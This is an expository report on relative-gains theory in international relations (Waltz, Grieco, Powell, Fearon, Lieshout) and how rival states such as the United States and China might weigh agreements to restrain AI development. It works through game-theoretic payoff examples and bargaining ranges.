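# Relative gains concerns between rival states as AI grows in strategic value

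## What are absolute and relative gains, and why does the difference matter for AI?

In international relations, a state's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gets compared with having no agreement, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. A state can gain in absolute terms while losing in relative terms. Suppose two rival states negotiate a limit on artificial intelligence (AI) that both would keep. The limit is worth 10 to state A and 15 to state B, in whatever mix of safety and wealth their governments care about, and without a deal both get 0. A signs if it cares only about absolute gains, because 10 is more than 0. If it cares only about relative gains, it may refuse a deal that would have made it safer or richer, because it would end up 5 behind B.

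B's extra 5 harms A only if B can later turn an economic or technical gain into power to use against A, a step known as conversion. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains can block a deal that benefits everyone only if two conditions both hold. The states must be unable to promise credibly that they will not use an advantage from the deal to extract more later, and they must be unable to divide the benefits in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. These conditions are hard to meet together. If A and B start out as equals, for example, B could give A 2.5 in money or market access, so that each gains 12.5 and there is no gap to worry about. If A still refuses, there must be another reason, perhaps that nothing B can offer would make up for the kind of advantage B gains.

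The promise is hard to make because of anarchy, which means that no authority above states can enforce their promises or protect them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that the problem arises even among states that are satisfied with the status quo. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and a rival that is friendly today may not be in ten years. Scholars disagree about what this means for cooperation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, contrasts neoliberal institutionalists, who assume that states care mainly about absolute gains and stress the prospects for cooperation, with structural realists, who assume that states care largely about relative gains and stress conflict. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* attacks the institutionalist view from a realist position.

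A situation is positive-sum if the parties can do better in total by cooperating, and zero-sum if whatever one gains the other loses. The limit in the example is positive-sum, since it creates 25 units where there were none. But how A and B split the 25 is zero-sum, because every unit that moves to A comes from B. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) argues that all gains are relative, because states bargain over things they can divide, and any division leaves one side with less of what it wanted. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their contested border. India got less than it wanted, and the essay treats any goodwill that followed as a separate benefit, not part of the division. The argument is sound for dividing a fixed quantity, but it doesn't settle the choice between 25 units and none,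 which A and B also face.

### The prisoner's dilemma

After rival states agree on terms, each must still decide whether to keep them. The standard tool for thinking about that decision is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In the usual story, interrogators question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other.

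The table below applies the same structure to two states, A and B, each deciding whether to restrain or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 5 by breaking the agreement and racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so game theorists call racing a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Neither state can improve its result by stopping alone, because it would drop from 1 to 0.

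This reasoning holds even if neither state cares about the gap between their scores. A races because it scores higher by racing whatever B does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). This matters for interpreting the evidence on AI, because a government might race out of concern for its rival's gains, or only because restraint would leave it worse off whatever its rival did.

Caring about the gap does make cooperation harder, though. If A scores each outcome only by its lead over B, mutual restraint and mutual racing both score 0, because the two sides tie in both. The 2 extra units that restraint would bring each side no longer count, and a positive-sum game becomes zero-sum. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors and sees them as an important reason for treating international anarchy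 as a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can make cooperation possible for states that count absolute gains. If A and B face the same choice every year, a state that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and then, if its rival responds by racing from then on, only 1 a year. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year. Whether this difference deters cheating depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's 3 is worth 2.7 now, and with 0.1 it is worth 0.3.

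The idea has some support beyond the arithmetic. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) combined a mathematical model with a computer tournament and found that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among uncooperative players and persist once established. The paper covered organisms from bacteria to primates, so it shows that reciprocity can work without a central authority, but it leaves open whether two nuclear-armed governments would cooperate this way.

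For two rival states to sustain cooperation, they must not know which round will be the last. If both know, neither can punish cheating in that round, so both race in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. They must also be able to detect cheating quickly. In Fearon's model, a longer delay before a state can detect and answer a violation makes an agreement harder to enforce, because the cheater enjoys the higher payoff for longer. The patience that makes a deal enforceable can also delay its signing, because states that care a great deal about the future expect to live with the terms for a long time and so have more reason to hold out for better ones.

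### What restraint on AI could cover

Restraint here means that both rivals observe a limit on developing AI, deploying it or using it militarily. The most ambitious proposals concern training frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review calls for a worldwide moratorium on frontier development and for international restrictions on superintelligence. They regard verification as a key issue, both whether anyone could check compliance and whether states would accept the monitoring required. A limit on deployment would be looser, since both sides could still build systems but could not release or use the riskiest ones.

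Limits on military AI could be narrow. For instance, both states could keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and several nations have already given assurances that they will. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep such a commitment, partly because a weaker state that is falling behind might want to automate launch decisions.

A state could also offer access to advanced computer chips in a bargain, because training frontier AI takes huge numbers of them and one state can sell or withhold what another needs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, though it has loosened those controls, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip under certain conditions. Limits that rely on hardware may also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let developers build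 superintelligence on widely accessible machines.

These forms of restraint would probably divide their benefits between rivals differently. A cap on the size of training runs stops the leading state at once, while the state behind can keep catching up until it reaches the cap. An immediate freeze on all training locks the lead in place. A ban on automated launch decisions barely changes the AI gap. Two governments that watch the gap might therefore find one kind of limit easy to accept and another impossible, even if every limit made both countries safer.

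### What makes AI strategically valuable

The strategic value of AI is what it adds to a state's military power, economic growth and speed of research. Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that.

Abraham and colleagues write that the first state to make decisive advances in AGI could plausibly gain influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. They also cite estimates of AI's economic value as high as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Growth on that scale need not set states against each other, since one country's new medicines or cheaper goods can benefit the other through trade. Military advantage is much closer to zero-sum, because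 a weapon that makes one side stronger usually leaves the other more vulnerable.

Faster research is harder to classify. AI already helps engineers build the next generation of AI, and Rendall and colleagues describe how this could become self-reinforcing, with each generation better at improving its successor and at designing the hardware it runs on. A modest lead might then grow quickly into a decisive advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. But they also report that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that espionage might wipe out a lead soon after a state gains it. How much a state should fear being slightly behind depends heavily on whether a small lead would grow and last.

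The possibility of a decisive advantage also weakens the argument that repeated interaction encourages restraint. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI's arrival as a one-time event that ends the game, so in their model restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and harder when it may be close. The 2025 essay on absolute and relative gains argues that once either player can wipe out its opponent, the two are playing a different game, because nobody is left to retaliate.

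Whether the AI race has this structure depends on how the gain from accelerating compares with the added danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets a large prize, the other gets a smaller one from adopting the technology, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same expected harm from the added danger. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times out of four. If both keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. Accelerating alone raises that to 8, minus the harm. If the harm is below 2, each country is better off accelerating whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, each would rather stay cautious as long as the other does, and the main obstacle is trust.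 Jervis describes this kind of situation as a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat best if they all wait for the stag but may leave to chase a rabbit if they suspect that someone else will.

In this model, the gap between 10 for coming first and 2 for coming second is between two possible outcomes for the same country, whereas relative gains concern the gap between a country and its rival. A government could race hard for the larger prize without caring what its rival ends up with. Talk of a "race", or of the need to "win" it, is therefore weak evidence that relative gains are driving policy. Better evidence would be a state accepting a loss to hold its rival back, or rejecting a limit it would have welcomed if its rival had gained less from it.

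### The claim in two steps

The worry that AI will prevent agreement between the United States and China combines two claims. The first is that AI's rising military and economic value makes each state care more about the gap between its gains and the other's. The second is that the more they care about this gap, the fewer agreements both would accept.

Higher stakes alone do not make a state refuse a deal that favors its rival. Let the relative-gains weight be the amount a state subtracts from its own payoff for each unit its rival receives. With a weight of 0.5, A values the deal of 10 and 15 at 10 minus 7.5, or 2.5, and signs. If AI becomes twice as important and the payoffs double to 20 and 30, the gap grows from 5 to 10, but A values the deal at 5 and still signs. A refuses only if the weight itself rises enough, say to 0.8, which would put the original deal at minus 2. The claim that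 the weight rises as AI becomes more valuable therefore needs its own reason. The obvious candidate is conversion, since the more easily a lead in AI becomes power over others, the more A ought to worry about each unit B receives. The 2025 essay credits Powell with a similar idea from 1994, that concern for relative gains is a product of the security environment and so needs explaining. The older debate had simply assumed that concern.

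In an example from Jervis, Americans' views on a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb depended on how dangerous they thought it would be to come second to the Soviet Union. Opponents thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was close to certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

The claim about agreements concerns the range of acceptable deals, meaning all divisions of the benefits of restraint that both states prefer to no agreement. As A's weight rises, lopsided deals such as 10 and 15 drop out before equal ones such as 12.5 and 12.5. How much of the range remains depends on how evenly the states can divide the benefits and how much restraint is worth to both. A danger that threatened both countries could make restraint worth more to them while AI's military value raised the weight.

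## Why would a state refuse a deal that makes it better off?

A state that turns down a deal worth 10 to it because its rival would get 15 may dislike being behind. Or it may care only about its own welfare and expect the rival to use the extra 5 against it later. The refusal looks the same from outside, but the two motives lead to different predictions. A dislike of gaps is a preference that affects every negotiation, whereas fear of a rival depends on what the rival can do, which changes with weapons, geography and the cost of war. International relations scholars spent much of the 1980s arguing about preferences, but in 1991 Powell showed that circumstances alone could produce the same behaviour.

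### Waltz, Keohane and the problem of cheating

The realist position goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In a passage that Grieco quotes in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Waltz argues that insecure states with a chance of mutual gain must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain would split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Even if neither government has bad intentions, uncertainty about what the other will want and do later is enough to stop them from cooperating.

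Waltz argues that states that feel insecure watch the gap between their own gains and a rival's because of what the rival could do with its gain. His argument in this passage covers only those states, and it doesn't require them to dislike gaps as such.

The institutionalists accepted much of this account. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane assumed that states are selfish and that nobody can enforce their promises, then tried to show that realists were too pessimistic even on these assumptions. He and Robert Axelrod, who ran the computer tournaments on reciprocity, saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Repeated dealings help deter cheating, and so do international institutions. Institutions make violations easier to spot and agreements easier to negotiate, and they link issues so that a government that cheats on one agreement puts others at risk.

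All this assumes that each state judges a deal by its own gains. Arthur Stein, who worked in the same tradition, acknowledged that this is a liberal idea of self-interest. The institutionalists allowed exceptions, which Grieco records in his notes. Keohane thought gaps in gains could block cooperation over "positional goods" such as status, where one country can rise only if another falls. Charles Lipson expected gaps to matter in security affairs but not in economic ones. So the institutionalists claimed that gaps matter in only a few areas, not that states always ignore them.

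### Grieco's defensive positionalists

Grieco replied in 1988 that the institutionalists had addressed cheating but not the gap between states' gains. If a treaty brings B more than A every year, B pulls further ahead even if nobody ever breaks the treaty, and better monitoring does not change that. Grieco holds that in any relationship a state's basic goal is to keep others from improving their relative capabilities. He therefore expects a state to refuse an agreement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

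Grieco calls such states "defensive positionalists". They are positional because they judge how well they are doing by comparison with others, and defensive because they want to avoid falling behind but may not want to get ahead. Oran Young had instead taken realists to mean that states seek the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa had suggested that a state may get satisfaction from widening its lead. Grieco allows that some states may be like that, but he thinks all states fear that a gap in gains will strengthen someone else.

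To express this mathematically, he wrote a state's utility as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k, which has no upper limit, is the state's sensitivity to gaps between the two. When k is 0, the state considers only V. When k is 1, it loses one unit of utility for each unit by which W exceeds V.

The relative-gains weight ψ measures the same attitude on a scale from 0 to 1. Rearranging Grieco's formula gives (1 + k)V − kW, and dividing by 1 + k gives V − ψW, where ψ = k/(1 + k). The division changes the units but not which deals the state accepts. The table below shows A's utility under Grieco's formula for the deal of 10 and 15, and for a more lopsided one of 25 and 60 from Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), a critique of Grieco.

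| k | ψ | A's utility from 10 and 15 | A's utility from 25 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | −45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −15 | −150 |

A accepts a deal when its utility is above 0. It therefore signs the deal that gives it 10 and its rival 15 as long as k is below 2. But it refuses the deal that gives it 25 and its rival 60 once k passes about 0.71, even though its own gain from that deal is two and a half times as large.

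Grieco thinks k is always above zero, even between allies, but varies widely. He expects it to be lowest in what Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of countries, such as Canada and the United States, that are confident they will not fight each other. He expects it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue concerns security, when the state's own power is in decline, and when gains turn easily into capabilities. Grieco compares k with the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state feels it must match a rival's new weapons.

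The formula does not quite fit the label. If A gets 15 and B gets 10, a k of 1 gives A a utility of 20, because the formula adds A's lead of 5 to its gain. A purely defensive state would value the deal at 15. The difference matters in bargaining because two states that only fear being behind can settle on an equal split, but if both want to be ahead, no deal can satisfy them both.

Grieco's predictions also differ from those of the institutionalists. Institutionalists expect states to want lasting agreements, because expecting to keep dealing with each other deters cheating, but Grieco's account implies that a state that fears a widening gap should want agreements it can leave. Institutionalists think small groups cooperate best because members can watch each other, whereas Grieco expects more partners to help, since a state that gains less than one partner may gain more than another. The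 two sides also disagree about deals whose benefits spread to other areas, such as industrial cooperation that also strengthens the military, and most cooperation on AI would be of this kind. Institutionalists consider the extra benefits another reason to sign, but Grieco considers them another way for the gains to be unequal.

Grieco also proposed hard tests for both theories. Rich allies have little to fear from trading with each other, so evidence that they still worry about relative gains would strongly support realism. He went on to study trade codes among such allies. Institutionalists, he wrote, should look for success where it is least likely, ideally in military dealings between East and West. By that standard, a durable limit on military AI that both the United States and China accepted would be strong evidence for the institutionalists.

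In Grieco's account, unequal gains need not prevent a deal, because the state that gains more can compensate the other. During the 1968–70 negotiations over Nordek, a proposed economic arrangement among the Nordic countries, Sweden helped attract Norway by offering most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

### What happens if there is no deal?

Lieshout points out that Grieco's formula and his written rule give different results. Under the rule, a state refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more, so it should refuse the deal in which it gains 25 and its partner gains 60. But with a k of 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and it accepts. Grieco introduced k to show how hard cooperation is, but a k of 1 or less can make cooperation easier than the rule would allow. The mismatch is worse when the gap is small. If A gets 25 and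 B gets 26, A refuses under the formula only if k is above 25.

Lieshout takes this as a sign that the formula fails to capture realism. It could equally be a sign that the rule was too strict, since it would be very strange for a government to give up 25 just to stop a rival from getting 26. Under the formula, though, Grieco can no longer conclude that cooperation will fail just because there is a gap. He would need to know how large k is, and whether the deal is uneven enough for that k to matter.

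Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco ignores the status quo, meaning what a state gets if it refuses the deal. A state may hate that its ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, but it will still sign if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, has the same logic. The driver who swerves does worse than the one who doesn't, but far better than if they had crashed. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner should still refuse if it is better off with no deal.

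This can be fixed by applying the formula to the outcomes with and without a deal and comparing the results. Suppose that without a limit on AI, A would gain nothing and B would gain 20. A deal that gives A 10 and B 15 would leave A 5 behind instead of 20, so A would sign it even if it cared only about the gap. A laggard that expects to lose an unrestrained race should therefore be easier to satisfy than one that expects to catch up, whatever weight it puts on relative gains.

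Lieshout suggests his own formula, in which a state's utility is a weighted average of its own payoff and the difference between the two payoffs. This works out to its own payoff minus a fraction, ψ, of its rival's. He expects ψ to be largest when two states are similar in power and close to each other, either geographically or politically. A much stronger state has little to fear if a weak neighbour gets richer, and the weak one can't risk a quarrel. When two states are nearly equal, any gain by one may look like a threat to the other, especially in an unpredictable international system.

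Setting ψ to 1, the top of the scale, also creates a problem for realists, who often describe anarchy as a tragedy in which states that would all prefer peace end up arming against each other. Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that a truly zero-sum world leaves no tragedy for anarchy to explain. A tragedy requires an outcome that both states would have preferred but failed to reach, and a zero-sum world has none. Even a world government with perfect powers of enforcement couldn't make both states better off. This objection applies to the claim that states care only about relative gains, but not to Grieco's formula, because V still counts for something at any finite k.

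### Powell's model

Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximize profit, so they attribute the monopolist's higher prices to its market rather than to greater greed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains that the two camps in international relations did the opposite, keeping the same simple game and changing what the players wanted. Powell proposed holding preferences fixed and changing the constraints.

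In one model, each state cares only about its own payoff. The states can cooperate, but one may gain more than the other. Either can also use force, and the one that gained more is more likely to win. Each state therefore considers what the other will do with its gains before agreeing to cooperate.

Suppose A and B each hold territory worth 100 and are considering the deal that gives A 10 and B 15. Without the deal, they stay evenly matched, and each would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war. With it, B uses its larger gain to build stronger forces, and its chance rises to 60 percent. The winner of a war takes all the territory, worth 200, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

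If fighting costs 10, B expects 0.6 × 200 − 10, or 110, from an attack after the deal, which is more than the 100 it already holds, so it attacks. A then expects a total of 80, with 10 from the deal and 0.4 × 200 − 10, or 70, from the war. If A refuses the deal, an attack is worth only 0.5 × 200 − 10, or 90, to either side, so neither attacks and A keeps its 100. A foresees this and refuses the deal.

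If fighting costs 30 instead, B would get only 90 by attacking after the deal, so B doesn't attack. A would then end up with 110, so A signs. A's decision changes only because war costs more, since its goals and the deal are the same as before.

When fighting costs 10, A rejects a gain of 10 if B gets 15 but accepts a gain of 8 if B also gets 8, because an equal deal leaves the odds even. To someone who saw A's choices only at that cost, A would appear to dislike gaps, and the choices fit any ψ between about 0.67 and 1. The model produces this behaviour without assuming a dislike of gaps, whereas Grieco's formula assumes one.

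In this example, B attacks if the cost of fighting is less than (p − 0.5) × 200, where p is its chance of winning after the deal. Conversion can then be defined fairly exactly as how far p moves for each unit of the gap. If the extra 5 raised B's chance to 70 percent, fighting would have to cost at least 40 for A to sign safely. A bigger prize would also raise this threshold, because it makes a given shift in the odds worth more.

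B can profit from its advantage without fighting. If war costs 10, it would leave A with 70 on average, so A would give up territory worth up to 30 to avoid it. B can get this territory by threatening war, and A ends up with 80 either way. A government can therefore have good reason to worry about a rival's gains even if it thinks war is unlikely.

Powell concludes that one model can account for many of the differences between realists and institutionalists. If war would do little enough harm to the state starting it that force is a real option, unequal deals break down, as realists expect. If war would do too much harm, a rival cannot use its larger gain against the other state, and cooperation becomes possible, as institutionalists expect. Both views can therefore be right about different periods or different pairs of states.

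Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggests that Grieco's formula could serve as a reduced form, which records how states end up behaving without showing the interaction behind it. But a reduced form works only while the circumstances behind it stay the same, and Grieco seems to claim the formula for every state and every situation. Suppose an analyst had estimated A's weight ψ at 0.8 when fighting cost 10. If the cost then rose to 30, that weight would still predict a refusal, but A would sign.

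### When the states bargain over power itself

If B can threaten as well as attack, A and B might avoid the problem by bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies the hardest version, where what they are dividing is itself a source of power. In each round of his model, state 1 proposes a division of territory and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them, and the odds depend on how much territory each held in the previous round. Any land that state 2 gives up now therefore weakens it in the next round, and state 1 can't credibly promise not to demand more.

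State 2 makes the first concession rather than fight, as long as the odds of winning a war change smoothly with territory. There is then always a demand small enough that accepting it is no worse for state 2 than fighting, and because war is wasteful, state 1 prefers making that demand to provoking a war. The result is a series of small demands and concessions, which strategists call salami tactics.

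In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. State 1's share then grows each round by c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor and c is the cost of a war to state 2, in units where the whole territory yields 1 per round. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, state 2 gives up 1 percent of the territory each round, so if it starts with half, it loses everything in 50 rounds without a war. State 2 gives up more each round if it values the future less. If δ is 0.5, it loses everything in two rounds.

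Whether the slicing ever stops depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. Suppose each extra percentage point of territory raises a state's chance of winning by b percentage points. When b is below 1, which Fearon calls defense dominance, the bargaining settles at a stable division. If b is 0.5, with c still 1 and δ still 0.9, state 1 ends up with 70 percent of the territory, whatever the initial division. State 1 gets more than half because it makes all the proposals.

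When b is above 1, meaning offense is dominant, there is no such stable point. With a b of 2, state 1 eventually takes everything if it starts above 40 percent and shrinks to almost nothing if it starts below. A slightly unequal deal could then decide which state survives, so a state close to that threshold would have strong reason to refuse one.

In the model, war becomes possible again when power changes in jumps. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river or a mountain range, where a foothold on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. State 1 then cannot make a small demand, because even the smallest useful step is large, and state 2 may prefer to fight while it still can.

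If gains turn into power gradually, rivals can often adjust the terms and avoid a breakdown, although the weaker one may do badly. If some step brings a sudden leap in power, there may be no terms that both can accept. A steady lead in AI would be more like the first case, and a decisive advantage more like the second. But the model's two states know each other's costs and divide a fixed amount of land, so it is of little help in explaining deals that create something new for both, which is much of what makes an AI agreement attractive.

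### Trade with a country that might attack

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?*, build on Powell's idea with a model in which cooperation does create something new. Two countries are at peace, but both know they may fight later. Each divides its income among consumption, savings and arms. If conflict comes, their arms determine how they split the savings. The larger country has more savings to lose, while the smaller one can hope to take some of its rival's. In equilibrium, the smaller country saves a smaller share of its income and spends a larger share on arms.

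Trade always raises both countries' incomes in this model. The smaller country gains more relative to its size and spends a larger share of its gain on arms. Trade is still the best policy for both if they are similar in size, but if the difference is large enough, the larger country does better by refusing to trade at all. In the numerical results, the larger country generally refuses over a wider range of relative sizes when conflict is more likely.

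This seems to contradict Lieshout, who expected the fear of gaps to fade as the difference in power grows. The two can be partly reconciled, because a state's willingness to refuse a deal depends on how much it would give up as well as how much it fears the other side's gain. In the trade model, the larger country gains less from trade as its partner gets smaller, so it loses less by refusing. This can make it more willing to refuse even if it also fears the smaller country's gain less. Two near equals may worry about each other more but still have too much to lose by refusing.

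The model treats the chance of conflict as given, so trade can't make war less likely. Garfinkel and colleagues chose this assumption to ask when peace might be necessary for trade. But the assumption excludes one of the main liberal arguments for trade between rivals, that a country has more to lose from war with a good customer. If trade did reduce the chance of conflict, the larger country would refuse less often than the model predicts.

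### Is the question badly posed?

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal had found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and Grieco accused him of assuming the realist problem away. Powell replied by discussing what can be learned from different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

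Powell and Grieco differ most clearly on whether states would still care about the gap if force were ruled out. On Powell's logic that concern should disappear, at least if war is the only way to use an advantage. Grieco's k stays above zero even among allies. Evidence about close allies could help decide between them, but a finding that allies watch the gap wouldn't settle it. An ally might fear that a partner with a stronger industry will drive a harder bargain in the next round of trade talks. It would then be worried about how the partner could use its advantage, which doesn't require any dislike of the gap itself.

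Keohane also came to treat the importance of relative gains as conditional. In 1984 he had limited the problem to goods such as status. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* quotes a 1995 passage in which he and Lisa Martin argue that by working out when institutions can make a difference, institutionalists also show when realist claims hold. On this view, states are not always driven mainly by absolute gains or always by relative gains, and the task is to find out what shifts the balance.

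The political scientist Steven Miller, who wrote the essay, agrees that institutions can provide information and make promises more credible, but objects that Keohane and Martin explain the conditions no better than the realists do. Realists appeal to anarchy, which is always present and so can't explain why states cooperate in one decade and not in the next. Drawing on R. Harrison Wagner's 2007 critique, Miller argues that the debate is about which assumption to make, not about what states do, so no amount of evidence could end it. *'Less Filling, Tastes Great'* makes a related argument that the goals scholars attribute to states are by-products of something else, and that choosing a theory amounts to redescribing the strategic environment.

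The prisoner's dilemma made it easy to confuse a state's motives with its circumstances. Each player has a dominant strategy in a single round, as Powell notes in his 1994 review, so what a state does matches what it wants exactly, and a scholar who sees it defect can attribute this to its nature. The difference appears only in games where a state's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival.

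Miller and Wagner are right that "do states pursue absolute or relative gains?" is a poor question, since the same refusal fits both answers. Their criticism applies much less to the question of when a state will turn down a gain of 10 because its rival gets 15. Powell's answer depends on how damaging a war would be and how far the gap in gains shifts the odds of winning it, which analysts can at least estimate. That answer could also turn out to be wrong if war became far more damaging, other forms of pressure stayed weak, and governments kept refusing lopsided deals, which would suggest that they mind being behind in itself.

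The relative-gains weight, ψ, can still summarize how much a state fears that its rival will use its gains against it, as long as nobody treats the weight as a fixed trait. The claim that AI raises ψ then means that a lead in AI shifts the odds in a conflict more than other advantages do, arrives in jumps, or makes force less damaging to the state that uses it. The last possibility is especially important for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, which ought to make war so destructive that neither could gain by using a modest advantage to start one. If they still watch the gap for security reasons, they must expect either that the leader could use AI to get its way without a war, or that AI could one day weaken the nuclear deterrent.

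## How does watching the gap narrow the agreements both sides accept?

One can use the relative-gains weight ψ to calculate how many agreements a state's worry about its rival rules out. The state's utility is V − ψW, where V is its own payoff and W is its rival's. This leads to the same decisions as Grieco's formula when ψ = k/(1 + k).

Taylor had already studied players of this kind in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). They maximize a weighted average of their own payoff, V, and their lead over the other player, V − W. When the lead has weight ψ, this average equals V − ψW. Taylor calls this a Game of Difference. He was thinking of Hobbes's view that people seek eminence over one another, and he feared that this motive was particularly important between states. Except for the results credited to Taylor, the calculations below were derived from the formula for this report.

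### Dividing the benefits

Suppose a limit on AI creates a total benefit of 1, measured against what the two states would get without it. State A gets a share x and state B gets the rest, 1 − x. A prefers the deal to no deal if

x − ψ(1 − x) > 0, which means x > ψ/(1 + ψ).

B needs more than the same minimum, so A's share must stay below 1/(1 + ψ). The range of acceptable agreements lies between these limits, and its width is

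1/(1 + ψ) − ψ/(1 + ψ) = (1 − ψ)/(1 + ψ).

| ψ | Minimum share each state needs | A's shares that both accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | one third |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.56 | one ninth |
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0 |

The range shrinks fastest as the weight first rises from zero, and a weight of 0.5 already removes two thirds of it. But an equal split stays inside the range at every weight below 1, and at exactly 1 it leaves both states indifferent.

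Equivalently, a state signs if its own gain divided by its rival's is larger than ψ, so a state with a weight of 0.8 signs only if it gains more than 80 percent of what its rival gains. The deal of 10 and 15 has a ratio of 0.67, so A accepts it at a weight of 0.5 and refuses it at 0.8. The rule is the same for a purely defensive state, which dislikes being behind but gets nothing from being ahead, because only the state with the smaller gain ever has a reason to refuse, and both kinds of state value being behind in the same way.

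If only A watches the gap, with a weight of 0.8, its share can be anything from 0.44 to 1. The deals this rules out all favored B, so A's worry improves its bargaining position, provided B believes it. Fearon notes that negotiators are usually unsure of the least the other side would accept, which leaves room for bluffing. A government therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it minds a rival's gains, so its public complaints are weak evidence of its real ψ.

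Since the range never closes below a weight of 1, a deal fails only if the states can't agree on a split inside it. Snidal complained that realists had never explained when this would happen. Grieco replied in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to assume they would routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon, who reports the exchange, concludes that a relative-gains problem may have an effect only when there is also a bargaining problem.

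Concern about the gap may block agreements to limit AI because such limits come in a few fixed forms. If the only verifiable limit gives one state 70 percent of the benefit and the other 30, the state with 30 refuses once the weight it puts on its rival's gain passes 0.43. Money or access to chips could even out the split, but only if the states can agree on how much one owes the other.

The two sides might also disagree about what counts as an equal split. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states compare percentage gains, not absolute amounts. Suppose state A is twice the size of state B, and both compare percentages with a weight of 0.8. A now needs at least 0.62 of the benefit, and B will concede up to 0.71. Both would accept a two-to-one split in A's favor, but A would reject an equal split because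 it would let B grow twice as fast. If A compares percentages while B compares amounts, A still needs 0.62 but B will concede only 0.56, so no split satisfies both. A frontrunner and a laggard could easily end up in this position, since comparing percentages favors the frontrunner and comparing amounts favors the laggard.

### When neither side can be sure of the split

At a weight of 0.8 the acceptable range is only 11 percentage points wide, so the states would have to know the split quite precisely. Suppose they can estimate it only to within 10 points either way. A deal that they intend as 50–50 might turn out to be 40–60 or 60–40. For both to be sure of a result they can accept, the range must be at least 20 points wide:

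(1 − ψ)/(1 + ψ) ≥ 0.2, which means ψ ≤ 2/3.

Once ψ is above two thirds, no deal is safe for both states, not even an equal split. With an error of 20 points either way, the limit falls to 0.43. Probably no one could estimate even that closely how the United States and China would share the benefits of a cap on training runs, because the shares depend on what each would have built without the cap.

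This test is demanding, though, because a state that judged the 50–50 deal by its average result would still sign. The chance of getting 60 makes up for the chance of getting 40. Fearon acknowledges that uncertainty about future relative gains could in principle lead states to prefer the status quo to every possible division, but only if they are quite averse to risk. He credits Snidal with noticing that scholars of relative gains had not worked this out systematically.

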